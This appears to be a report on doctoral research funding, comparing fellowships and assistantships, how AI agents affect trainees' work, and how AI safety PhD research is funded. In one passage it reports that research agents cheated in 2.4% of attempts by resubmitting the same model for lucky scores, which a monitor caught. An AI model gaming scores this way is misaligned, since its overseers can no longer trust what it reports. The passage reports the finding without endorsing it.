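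More government funding seems to produce more PhDs. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, which uses records of nearly everyone who has earned a US science or engineering PhD since 1950, finds that one more government-funded trainee leads to roughly one more PhD. The increase would be much smaller if the government had mostly supported students whom universities would have funded anyway.

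### What students think their funding taught them

For *STEM doctoral students' skill development*, Grote, Patrick and colleagues (2021) surveyed 719 science and engineering students at 35 highly ranked US universities. They asked how much the students' main source of funding had helped them learn to do research, communicate, train and mentor others, and work in a team or manage a project. Students on external fellowships gave lower ratings than research assistants in all four areas. Teaching assistants gave the highest ratings for training and mentoring others, but lower ones than research assistants for research and for teamwork and project management.

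The wording of the survey questions favours assistantships. An assistantship is a job that students learn from doing, while a fellowship is money that lets them do other things. A fellow who learned a great deal in her lab might reasonably answer that her funding source taught her nothing, but an assistant who learned the same things in the same lab would credit her assistantship. The survey is therefore better evidence of where students think they learned their skills than of how skilled they are.

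Grote and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Feldon and others scored the methods sections of students' research proposals. Students who both taught and did research improved more at framing testable hypotheses and designing valid experiments than students who only did research. Explaining to beginners why an experiment needs a control may be good practice for designing experiments. In another study, however, most students saw teaching as a distraction from their degree.

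Assistantships also vary in how much they teach students. Most have no written job description, according to research that Grote and colleagues review, and some assistants never see how their tasks fit into the larger project. In interviews with 13 students outside the sciences, many thought their supervisors were too busy to train them properly and preferred to hire people who already had the skills. An assistantship gives the PI a reason to get good work out of a student, and one way to do that is to hire someone who needs no teaching.

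Research assistants have fared about as well as fellows in finding a first job, while teaching assistants have fared worse. Kinoshita and colleagues examined US citizens and permanent residents who earned PhDs between 1977 and 2016. In engineering, which included computer science, 15.8% of fellows, 17.8% of research assistants and 23.7% of teaching assistants were looking for work at graduation with no specific prospects. In biology, the figures were 16.4%, 15.7% and 22.6%. These figures are not adjusted for ability, and they don't show whether the jobs graduates found involved research.

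### Freedom from a project or from supervision

The NSF and NIH results conflict less than they appear to. The NSF study found career benefits for jobs in universities, while Blume-Kohout and Adhikari looked at research jobs more broadly. On that broader measure, the NSF fellowship had no clear benefit either. The estimated effect was a fall of 1.2 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 3.7 to a rise of 1.3. But even a fall of 3.7 points would be smaller than the gap of 4.6 to 11 points in biomedicine, so the use of different job measures can't fully explain why the results differ.

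The studies also differ in how long students went without an assistantship. The NSF fellowship pays for three years, and the winners who shared an advisor with a runner-up took about 5.3 years to finish after the award, so most winners probably spent about two years on other funding, often working on a PI's project. Students the biomedical study classed as mainly fellows or trainees may have done much less of that work. A few years of independence followed by work on a PI's grant might train people well, even if a whole PhD without such work would not.

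The field matters as well, and life scientists made up only 16% of the NSF sample. Engineers and mathematicians can do more of their work without a lab's equipment, so they may lose less by not being part of a PI's project. The comparison groups also differ, since the biomedical study grouped trainees with fellows. Trainees have the support of a programme, so their results may not apply to a student who wins her own funding.

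Students with the same fellowship can also have very different experiences. Suppose that two students in similar labs win the same award. The first keeps going to lab meetings, and her PI reads her drafts every week. She uses her freedom to test an idea that no current grant would cover. The second student's PI has a report due and spends the available time with the assistants whose results will go into it. After a year, the student discovers that she has been measuring the wrong thing, a mistake that anyone in the lab could have caught in the first month.

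The award freed the first student from a project but left the second without supervision. Fellowships will show better outcomes than assistantships in the data if most fellows are like the first student, and worse outcomes if most are like the second. The co-authorship results suggest that NSF fellows usually resemble the first. Their advisors had less reason than usual to keep them on safe work, and most seem not to have neglected them.

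Evidence from Portugal also favours funding that students win themselves. Grote and colleagues cite work by Horta and others, who found that students on competitive national PhD grants performed better in research, during and after the PhD, than students paid as assistants on research projects. Some of this difference may be due to selection, since winners of a national competition were probably stronger to begin with.

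### When the alternative is no funding

In some systems, doctoral students either receive a scholarship or have no funding. Nisticò (2014), in *The Effect of PhD Funding on Post-degree Research Career and Publication Productivity*, studied 7,892 people who earned Italian PhDs in the natural sciences, engineering and social sciences in 2004 or 2006. About 89% had received a scholarship, fellowship or assistantship. Three to five years after graduation, 58% of the funded graduates worked in research institutions, compared with 40% of those without funding.

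To remove the effect of ability, Nisticò used the share of places in each programme that came with a scholarship from the education ministry. Suppose two programmes each admit ten students and fund them in order of merit, but one has eight scholarships and the other has five. Only the students ranked sixth to eighth are funded in one programme and not the other, so the method measures the effect of funding on students like them.

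For these students, Nisticò estimates that funding raised the chance of working in a research institution by about 60 percentage points, and the chance of having more than three journal articles by about 50. Effects this large are hard to believe, since a 60-point increase would make a research job certain for a student who had a 40% chance of one without funding. Programmes with more scholarships may also have been better in other ways, although Nisticò adjusted for a measure of university quality and found no sign that these programmes attracted better students.

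His explanation is plausible even if his estimates are too high. Funded students did less part-time work during the PhD and spent more time visiting research groups abroad. Once he accounted for activities like these, funding no longer made a difference. A student already paid as a research assistant has less to gain because she doesn't need an outside job, which may be one reason the effects of the American fellowship are so much smaller.

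In *PhD students' excellence scholarships and their relationship with research productivity, scientific impact, and degree completion*, Larivière (2013) found that Quebec doctoral students with scholarships published more than those without, but the scientific impact of their papers was only slightly different. Scholarship holders were also more likely to graduate, especially if the federal government funded the award. Since these scholarships go to students with excellent records, many recipients would have published and graduated anyway.

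Scholarships were linked to a higher chance of graduating only for students who had published nothing. Perhaps students with a paper already have the support they need. But few Quebec students in the humanities and social sciences publish articles, so the students without papers may largely come from fields where assistantships are scarce and students need a scholarship to afford to stay.

### US federal funding in 2025 and 2026

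The number of new NSF fellowships has changed sharply from year to year. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks changes to US research funding, counts 2,036 in 2024 and 1,500 in 2025. The NSF had first announced only 1,000 for 2025. In 2026, the NSF reported that it would award fellowships to 2,500 of nearly 14,000 applicants. Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move* gives the number as 2,599, the most ever, with a stipend of $37,000 a year.

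Congress provided $325 million for the programme in both 2024 and 2025, so the fall in 2025 did not come from a smaller budget. According to Grant Witness, the NSF began to set aside funding for all three years of a new fellowship at once instead of one year at a time, which raised the amount it committed per new fellow from about $112,000 to $258,000.

A switch like this reduces the number of fellows even if the budget stays the same. Suppose an agency has always funded 2,000 new fellows a year for three years each, paying one year at a time. Its annual budget covers 6,000 fellow-years, 2,000 for each of three cohorts. In the year of the switch, it still owes 4,000 fellow-years to the two earlier cohorts, and the remaining 2,000 will cover all three years for only 667 new fellows. The next year it can afford 1,333 new fellows, and after that it is back to 2,000. Over the first two years,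 the agency funds 2,000 fewer new fellows than it would have without the switch, equal to one whole cohort, and it never makes up the difference.

The NSF probably did not fund all three years of every 2026 fellowship from that year's budget. Three years of stipends for 2,500 fellows come to $277.5 million, and the 2026 appropriation was only $285 million, which also had to cover payments to universities and any money still owed to earlier fellows. Grant Witness had expected about 1,100 awards, assuming the NSF would continue to fund all three years upfront.

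The NSF also limits what fellows can study. In early 2026, it returned some applicants' proposals without review as ineligible, even though they appeared to fall within the listed fields. One was a study of photosynthesis in bromeliads, according to Eos' *Graduate Students’ NSF Fellowship Applications Are Being “Returned Without Review”*. Scientific American reports at least 65 such cases, while the NSF said the number had not changed substantially from the year before. Second-year graduate students can no longer apply.

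NSF leaders have said they want to fund more AI research, but this has had a limited effect on the fellowships so far. Awards listed under AI or machine learning rose 17% to 103 in 2026, but the programme as a whole grew faster, so their share fell from about 6% to 4%. Engineering's share grew the most, from 27% to 35%. Some machine learning students may have applied under other headings.

The NIH made a similar switch to up-front funding in the second half of 2025. Grant Witness reports that, by the agency's analysis, this cut the number of new NIH awards by 15%. It also reports that Congress has since put some limits on the practice there. Cuts in project grants affect many students because these grants pay for research assistantships. Institutional training grants are small by comparison, making up 2.3% of the NIH's budget in 2022, according to *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated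 with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position*.

The next NSF competition closes between October 19 and 23, 2026. The University of Illinois Chicago's applicant guide, *NSF Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP)*, gives the expected number of fellowships as 1,500. Computer science is still eligible, but NSF's *Additional FAQ* says that one field and several sub-fields have been removed. The American Political Science Association (APSA 2026) has protested the removals, which it says include STEM education and several major social sciences. If the number of awards does fall by 1,000, most of the students who miss out will probably still do a PhD, but more of them will spend its first years on a project that a PI has chosen.

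## What changes when AI systems do trainees' work

A student on a PI's project earns part of her training by doing routine work, such as writing code, running experiments and reading the literature. AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out long tasks by writing and running code, can now do much of this work. A PI who uses them may need fewer students to produce the same papers, and students may lose some of the practice that used to train them.

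Suppose a first-year student costs her lab $75,000 a year, including the PI's time. Her routine work is worth $65,000 to the PI and her other work is worth $15,000, so the lab comes out $5,000 ahead. Then agents become able to do the routine work for $10,000. The PI now has no reason to value her routine work at more than that, so her work is worth $25,000 in total and the lab loses $50,000 a year. If her later research will be worth more than $50,000, someone should still train her, but her routine work no longer covers the cost.

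*Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed software engineering researchers. One respondent predicted that they would want less basic help from students, because teaching a student to do the work and check it would take much longer than doing it themselves with AI.

### What agents could do by late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

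OpenAI is reporting on its own product and calls the measurements preliminary. An AI classifier determined whether each task had succeeded, and the figures leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. That probably excludes much of the research whose quality is hard to judge.

The agents are also expensive when researchers use them heavily. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, about four times the annual stipend of a National Science Foundation fellow. A university lab would presumably use far less.

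Academics have tested agents on less well-defined work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for computing. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

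The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the project's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the graders rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. The one working on personas had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, having tried only the first and seen some basic positive results. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, whereas a PI would have sent a student back to work at the next weekly meeting.

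Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but companies have released stronger models since.

Agents did much better when they could score their own attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, saw how the model scored on public tests and proposed another.

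For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers got one attempt, with no revisions, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. A method scored zero overall unless it improved results on every one of the three to five tests. That made a single attempt risky, whereas an agent that scored zero could try again. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Two of the three authors were at Anthropic, whose model powered the agents, so this is also close to a self-report.

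The costs may matter more to a PI than who won. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus computing. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results, which weakens the hope that people will keep supplying the ideas. But people had chosen the behaviours and checked that the tests measured them, and they also needed to guard against cheating. A monitoring system found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, mostly resubmitting the same model to get a lucky score.

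Together, the studies suggest that agents can replace a beginner at getting an experiment to run and improving a score on a measure someone else has chosen. They are worse at judging whether the score means anything. The student in the first section did her most valuable work when she found out why her very high scores were wrong.

### Whether labs want fewer students

Cheaper routine work does not always reduce the demand for people who do it. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, explains why with a simple model:

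*h* = *e* × *x*

where *h* is the hours of assistance a project needs, *e* is the hours each analysis takes and *x* is the number of analyses. Suppose AI cuts *e* from ten hours to four. A project with 20 analyses then needs 80 hours instead of 200. But if the PI takes advantage of the lower cost to run 60 analyses, it needs 240. The PI wants more help than before if the project grows to more than 50.

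Economists seem to have expanded their projects. Fourie compared working papers by the same economist and found that economists thanked an average of 0.83 research assistants by name in papers that didn't disclose AI use, and 0.55 more in papers that did. The difference came entirely from papers where they had used AI for tasks such as coding and data work, rather than only for writing.

At the institutions in the study, the share of papers thanking assistants stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six. If AI had replaced many assistants, fewer papers should thank them, though an acknowledgement doesn't show how many hours an assistant worked. Economists who keep careful records might also be more likely both to disclose AI use and to thank assistants.

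Contaldi (2026) counted papers on a large preprint server and found that solo-authored papers rose by 70% within a year in mathematics and in condensed matter physics. They did not rise in experimental particle physics, where researchers need large teams to run the equipment. Contaldi is the sole author of his own paper, for which an AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction. A PI might once have given that project to a student.

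These counts leave out computer science and can't show whether the missing co-author was a student or another professor. Some of the solo authors may be students. *Return of the solo author* (2026) also reports a recovery in solo papers and finds that newcomers to research do not explain it, so some established researchers seem to be working alone more often.

In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) estimate that adopting a coding assistant reduced a firm's technical hiring by 29% after a year and shifted demand towards experienced workers. Adoption had no effect on the total number of technical staff. A company can hire people trained elsewhere, but if every employer does this, experienced people will eventually become scarce. Universities would then be under more pressure to train them, while PIs would have less reason to do so.

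### What people learn when AI helps

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on learning with AI. Fifty-two programmers, mostly working developers, had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

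The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the study was done. The gap is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the other group's score, though Shen and Tamkin call it a 17% reduction. They also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

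The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had practised this because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Someone supervising an agent needs the same skill.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, nearly as much as the group without AI, while the four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and people who ask conceptual questions may be better learners anyway.

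The assistant in that study only answered questions in a chat window. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits code directly. In the study, 54 computer science students, a few of them PhD students, built a small web game with either the agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent built more accurate games but understood their own code much less well. When everyone had to add features without the agent, the agent group did little better than the others, despite starting from better code.

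Students also remember less of the code that AI helps them write. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment with 55 programming students. Of those who worked alone, 85% could accurately recall a line of their code right afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used ChatGPT. However, remembering a line of code is a poor measure of skill, and few researchers need to do it.

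AI help doesn't always reduce understanding. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that it had no effect on how accurately people answered questions about code, although those with AI showed signs of greater mental effort. These participants had to understand code, while those in the other experiments had to write it and could let the AI do so. This suggests that the harm comes from skipping the work rather than from having AI available.

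None of these experiments followed PhD students in a lab, and *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026) describes graduate students doing empirical research as an underexplored group. The experiments also lasted about an hour, while a PhD takes years. A student who lets an agent handle an unfamiliar library may learn the library later, when something breaks, or use the time saved to learn something more useful.

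Supervisors may have trouble telling which students are learning. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, novices with an agent wrote code as accurate as that of experienced students but understood it less well. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a model of the job market for people who assist professors before starting a PhD, likewise predicts that polished routine work will reveal much less about a candidate's skill. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel of journal editors, one editor described doctoral students who used AI proficiently without fully understanding the methods behind its output. The panel discussed oral exams without AI as a remedy.

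### Less training, or training that someone pays for

Science may need to train fewer researchers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before a student who starts now would finish. If AI systems do most of the research she would have done later, *L* shrinks. In the example at the start of this section, training her stops being worthwhile once *L* falls below $50,000. Students who do train might also need less time, because they could leave some skills to agents. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that astrophysicists might one day earn the PhD on the job, and that students will enter the field only if they are reasonably sure of finding work in it.

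The opposite conclusion is that training becomes more valuable because judgement is now the scarce skill. Suppose agents let a researcher direct five projects instead of one. Her ability or inability to tell a real result from an accident would then affect all five. *L* would rise even as the student's routine work lost its value. PIs would still have little reason to pay for the student's training out of project grants, so a funder would have to pay for it openly, including the PI's teaching time.

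The evidence from 2026 favours the second view, since agents failed at the open-ended research that a PhD is meant to teach. But this conclusion rests heavily on two rejected papers, and agents may soon do better. A funder who expects judgement to stay scarce for only two or three years has little reason to start someone on training that takes six years.

It is also unclear how much routine work a student has to do to develop judgement. The student who found the leaked test questions had spent months with her own code and data. If an agent had done the work and reported the same high scores, she might never have checked them. But with an agent she might also have finished the project in a few weeks and done four more that year, giving her four more chances to be fooled and find out why. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction between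 students who question AI output, and so keep the difficulty they learn from, and students who copy it.

Her PI may not care which kind of student she is as long as the papers come out, and making her do by hand what an agent could do in an afternoon would delay the next paper.

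## How AI safety doctoral research is paid for

If AI agents do the routine work that used to justify a student's cost to her PI, someone else has to value her training enough to pay for it. In AI safety, a few philanthropic funders and a UK government institute already pay for doctoral research. Some choose a student and let her propose the work, while others fund a professor's project, and the professor may or may not hire students to do it.

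### Five years for a named student

The most complete package is the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and pays a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada. It also provides a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing. The stipend alone totals $200,000 over five years, whereas an NSF fellow gets slightly less per year and only for three years.

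A Buterin fellow doesn't depend on a PI's grant, but the institute funds only research on how AI could cause a catastrophe that permanently curtails humanity's potential, and on ways to prevent one. Work that only makes AI systems more capable doesn't qualify, nor does work on preventing autonomous car crashes.

The Future of Life Institute lists only 15 fellows in the programme, eight from 2022 and two each from 2024 and 2025. It is taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, and it has no date for reopening. According to the institute's *Fellowships* page, the pause also covers its postdoctoral fellowships and its PhD fellowships in US-China AI governance.

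### The half-pay condition

Buterin fellows must confirm that they know the institute considers working for certain AI companies, even on a safety team, "a net negative for humanity". They also agree to donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, if they take a job at one of these companies within two years of completing the fellowship. The money goes to a charity that the fellow and the institute both accept.

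The Future of Life Institute's condition covers companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and are not pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Its postdocs, who get $80,000 a year, accept the same terms, according to its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*.

Most funders assume that a graduate's later research (*L*) has positive value wherever she does it. The institute thinks that research has negative value at some employers, so it tries to control where graduates work.

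Suppose ten fellows graduate, and the institute values each fellow's later research at 100 if she stays out of these companies and at −50 if she joins one. Without the condition, five join, and the total is 5 × 100 − 5 × 50, or 250. With it, only three join, but some of the best applicants refuse the terms, so each fellow's later work has 20% less effect, good or bad. The total is then 7 × 80 − 3 × 40, or 440, so the condition is worth having despite the lost applicants. But a funder who also values safety research inside a company at 100 would put the total at 1,000 without the condition and 800 with it. The case for the condition therefore depends mainly on whether safety work at these companies helps or harms.

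The institute also says it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A student who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it, and the condition makes that job less tempting while she is still choosing her research questions. It also seems fair for a charity to get some of its money back when a company gains a trained researcher without paying for her PhD. The fellow knows the terms in advance and can still take the job.

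The main objection to the condition is that these companies hold the most advanced models and decide how to protect them, so a safety researcher may accomplish more inside one. By Anthropic's own account, a participant in its short fellowship developed a method for quickly blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the work became a key component of the safeguards on its deployed models. The condition would treat such a job the same as one making models more capable, while a graduate who left research to become a trader would keep all her pay.

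The wording also gives fellows a reason to delay taking a company job. The two-year limit applies to when a fellow takes the job, and the statement sets no end date for the donations. Under a literal reading, a fellow who joins after 23 months would donate half her pay for as long as she stays, while one who joins after 25 months would donate nothing. A fellow set on a company job could avoid the donations by doing a two-year postdoc first. It is also unclear what happens if one of the named companies starts to push for binding regulation.

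The condition will also deter some people more than others. On a salary of $400,000, a fellow would keep $200,000 before tax, which is still several times what a postdoc earns. People who would join for the money have more reason to reconsider than those who would join because they believe in the work, though the institute objects to either group joining.

### Help for students whom someone else pays

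The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, funds research on how AI systems and people with different goals can cooperate. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that the foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, or about 6%. All 14 get annual budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, along with travel to events and contact with the foundation's researchers. Only the fellows ranked in the top 1% of applicants, called Scholars, also get money to live on, and 1% of 240 would be two or three people.

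The Cooperative AI Foundation pays a Scholar up to $40,000 a year for up to three years, minus any stipend she already has. If her university pays her $25,000, the foundation adds $15,000. Subtracting the stipend makes the foundation's money go further, but if her university then gives her a $5,000 raise, the foundation pays $5,000 less and she gains nothing. A department that knew this would have little reason to give her the raise.

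Most of the 14 therefore depend on someone other than the foundation for their pay. One already has an NSF fellowship. If another is a research assistant, her PI has as much say over her project as before, and the foundation's computing budget only makes the project easier to do.

Applicants propose their own research. The foundation renews its support each year as long as the work stays on cooperative AI, even if it has moved away from the original proposal. This gives students considerable freedom to follow a surprising result. But the foundation generally doesn't count aligning one AI system with one person as cooperative AI, so a student whose PI moved her to such a project could lose the support.

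The Cooperative AI Foundation's first round, which closed in October 2024, looked more like a full fellowship. The foundation offered to cover tuition where necessary and to renew the award for the duration of the PhD. It judged applicants partly on their career aspirations and their potential for research "both during your PhD and afterwards". The 2026 criteria leave out both phrases. This may only be an edit, but the terms have also moved from funding a person towards helping with research that someone else is paying for.

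The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* offers budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, as well as access to a community of researchers. Applications for the next round close on December 20, 2026.

### Projects bought from professors

In the first round of the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The average grant was about £450,000. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications.

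OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the funding, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also joined the coalition. A student on one of these grants may therefore be paid partly by a company that the Future of Life Institute would prefer she not work for, and whose models she may need to criticise.

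The rules in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) strongly suggest that the programme was designed to fund research rather than training. PhD students could collaborate on a project but could not lead an application unless their university employed them. The grant could pay salaries but not "training and development", because the institute expected teams to have the necessary skills already. It recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, and it normally paid monthly in arrears, after teams reported on their milestones.

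Students still learn on such projects, but regular milestones give a PI even more reason than a grant renewal would to choose low-risk work for them. One applicant complained that the start date, two weeks after the funding decision, left no time to recruit anyone. Such a short gap favours labs that already have a trained student with time to spare. Even a two-year grant covers only about a third of a six-year PhD, so the PI has to find other funding for the rest.

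The UK AI Security Institute first said that another round would open in summer 2026. Applications are now closed, and the institute says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. In 2025 it also launched a Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project (UK AI Security Institute, *Grants*). Applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the money, and whether it would happen anyway is also the right question to ask about *N*.

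Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that focuses on academic research, also makes project grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public information and best guesses, puts the foundation's AI safety giving at $10 million across 27 grants in 2025 and forecasts about $20 million in 2026.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a listing by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The total including security and efforts to bring people into the field was $351 million in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

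Neither total includes a separate figure for universities, so the amount that pays for doctoral research can't be calculated from them. The largest recent grants that Coefficient Giving describes went to organisations outside universities: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research group, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Resolution grant could pay 800 students $40,000 a year for five years, excluding tuition. But those students would not finish until the early 2030s, and Coefficient Giving says it currently has more promising projects than people to work on them.

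Some of Coefficient Giving's money reaches universities through professors. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced in December that the two would receive $412,500 over two years to make AI systems safer and more reliable. Any student they hire with it is effectively a research assistant. Other money passes through an intermediary. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes grants to academics and independent researchers, paid out of $12 million from Open Philanthropy. An expert has to nominate the researcher, which presumably makes it hard for an unknown student to get a grant.

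Coefficient Giving also pays individuals, including PhD students, through a programme described in its *Career development and transition funding*. Proposals can't exceed 250 words, and Coefficient Giving aims to review them within six weeks. Applicants have to show that the grant would make a difference, either because they can't find enough money elsewhere or because their other funding comes with significant restrictions, such as teaching duties or limits on what they can study. A salaried assistant whose PI has fixed her topic could therefore qualify.

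Under this rule, Coefficient Giving will turn down some of its best applicants because other funders want them too. That seems justified, since the grants then go to people whose plans the money can change. One recipient, Cecil Abungu, said that without his grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his PhD at Cambridge. Part-time work of this kind also seemed to hold back unfunded students in Italy.

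None of the larger AI safety funders seems to give departments training grants. The nearest equivalent is Coefficient Giving's support for programmes and events, which can include scholarship and fellowship schemes, according to a University of Washington funding notice. The organisation running such a scheme would pick the students and could add courses or mentoring.

### Who picks the project and who supervises

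| Route | Closest form | Who picks the project | Who supervises | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute PhD fellowship | Fellowship | The student, within the institute's topic | A PI whose grants may not depend on her | People |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, Scholars | Fellowship that tops up other pay | The student, subject to any other funder's terms | Her existing or future PI | Both |
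| Cooperative AI Foundation, other fellows | Supplement to other funding | Depends on who pays her stipend | Her existing or future PI | Both |
| Alignment Project | Research assistantship | The PI, with advice from the UK institute | A PI who has to meet milestones | Papers |
| Coefficient Giving, grants to professors | Research assistantship | The PI | A PI who needs the results | Papers |
| Coefficient Giving, grants to individuals | Fellowship | The student, if a PI agrees | A PI who may not need the results | People |
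| Coefficient Giving, grants to programmes | Training grant, roughly | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme | People |

The evidence on NSF fellows is reassuring about supervision, but most of them probably also spent time on a PI's project. A Buterin fellow has five years of support and may never work on one, so she is more like the biomedical fellows and trainees who were less likely than research assistants to take research jobs.

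The student does have some protection, since a professor has usually backed her admission. The Future of Life Institute requires each of its postdocs to have a mentor who commits in writing to support the fellow's safety research, according to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute*. A funder could ask a PhD advisor for the same promise at no cost, and it would be more useful if the advisor also committed to how often they will meet.

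A student on an Alignment Project grant runs the opposite risk. Her PI needs the results and will notice if she gets stuck, but she may never practise choosing a question. The UK institute can also have one of its alignment researchers discuss the work with the team. If the student joins those conversations, she gets something like the second mentor that most machine learning students lack.

### Shorter and more expensive by the month

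AI companies offer much shorter programmes. Anthropic's fellows spend four months on projects pitched by its researchers. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing, or about $60,000 in total, which is about six times the research fund that a Buterin fellow gets. OpenAI's fellowship runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). It provides a stipend, computing and mentors, and fellows must produce substantial work, such as a paper or dataset.

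A four-month programme is one-fifteenth the length of a five-year PhD, so a funder can change its mind about a topic or a person far sooner. But four months leaves little time for a project to fail and for the fellow to work out why. More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined the company full-time, so the programme also gives it an extended period to assess possible employees.

### Judging the results

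The Future of Life Institute lists 15 papers as results of its PhD fellowship. Eleven are from the Jinesis AI Lab, run by Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow who is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Ten of the eleven have first authors other than Jin. If some of those first authors are students she trained, the list already includes a little of the later research that a funder hopes for when it supports a person rather than a project.

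But a list of papers is not an evaluation, and 15 fellows are too few to compare with runners-up, as economists did for the NSF fellowship. That award raised PhD completion by about 2.5 percentage points, which would mean about 0.4 additional completions among 15 fellows. Several funders would have to pool their records, follow winners and runners-up for years, and record who finished, who chose the project and who still works on safety.

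The Alignment Project requires each team to submit a final report on its findings and deliverables. The report should help the UK institute judge the research, but a team could complete it without saying whether its students learned anything.

Coefficient Giving profiles four recipients of its career grants, all of whom still work or study in the field. It presumably chose them because their grants turned out well. One of them, Bryce Cai, used his grant to move into AI safety from a biology software start-up, not to do a PhD. He estimates that the move would have taken several months longer without it. This estimate is more informative than a list of his later work would be, because it suggests that he would have entered the field anyway and that the grant only sped up the move.

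## How academic alignment groups produce papers and researchers

A student with any of this funding still needs somewhere to train, and one option is an academic alignment group, a university research group that works mainly on AI safety. Examples are the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley and the groups of Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, David Bau at Northeastern University and David Krueger at the University of Montreal. Their web pages and CVs show roughly who does the work and where people go after they leave. Some entries are years out of date, so counts based on them are approximate.

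### Four groups

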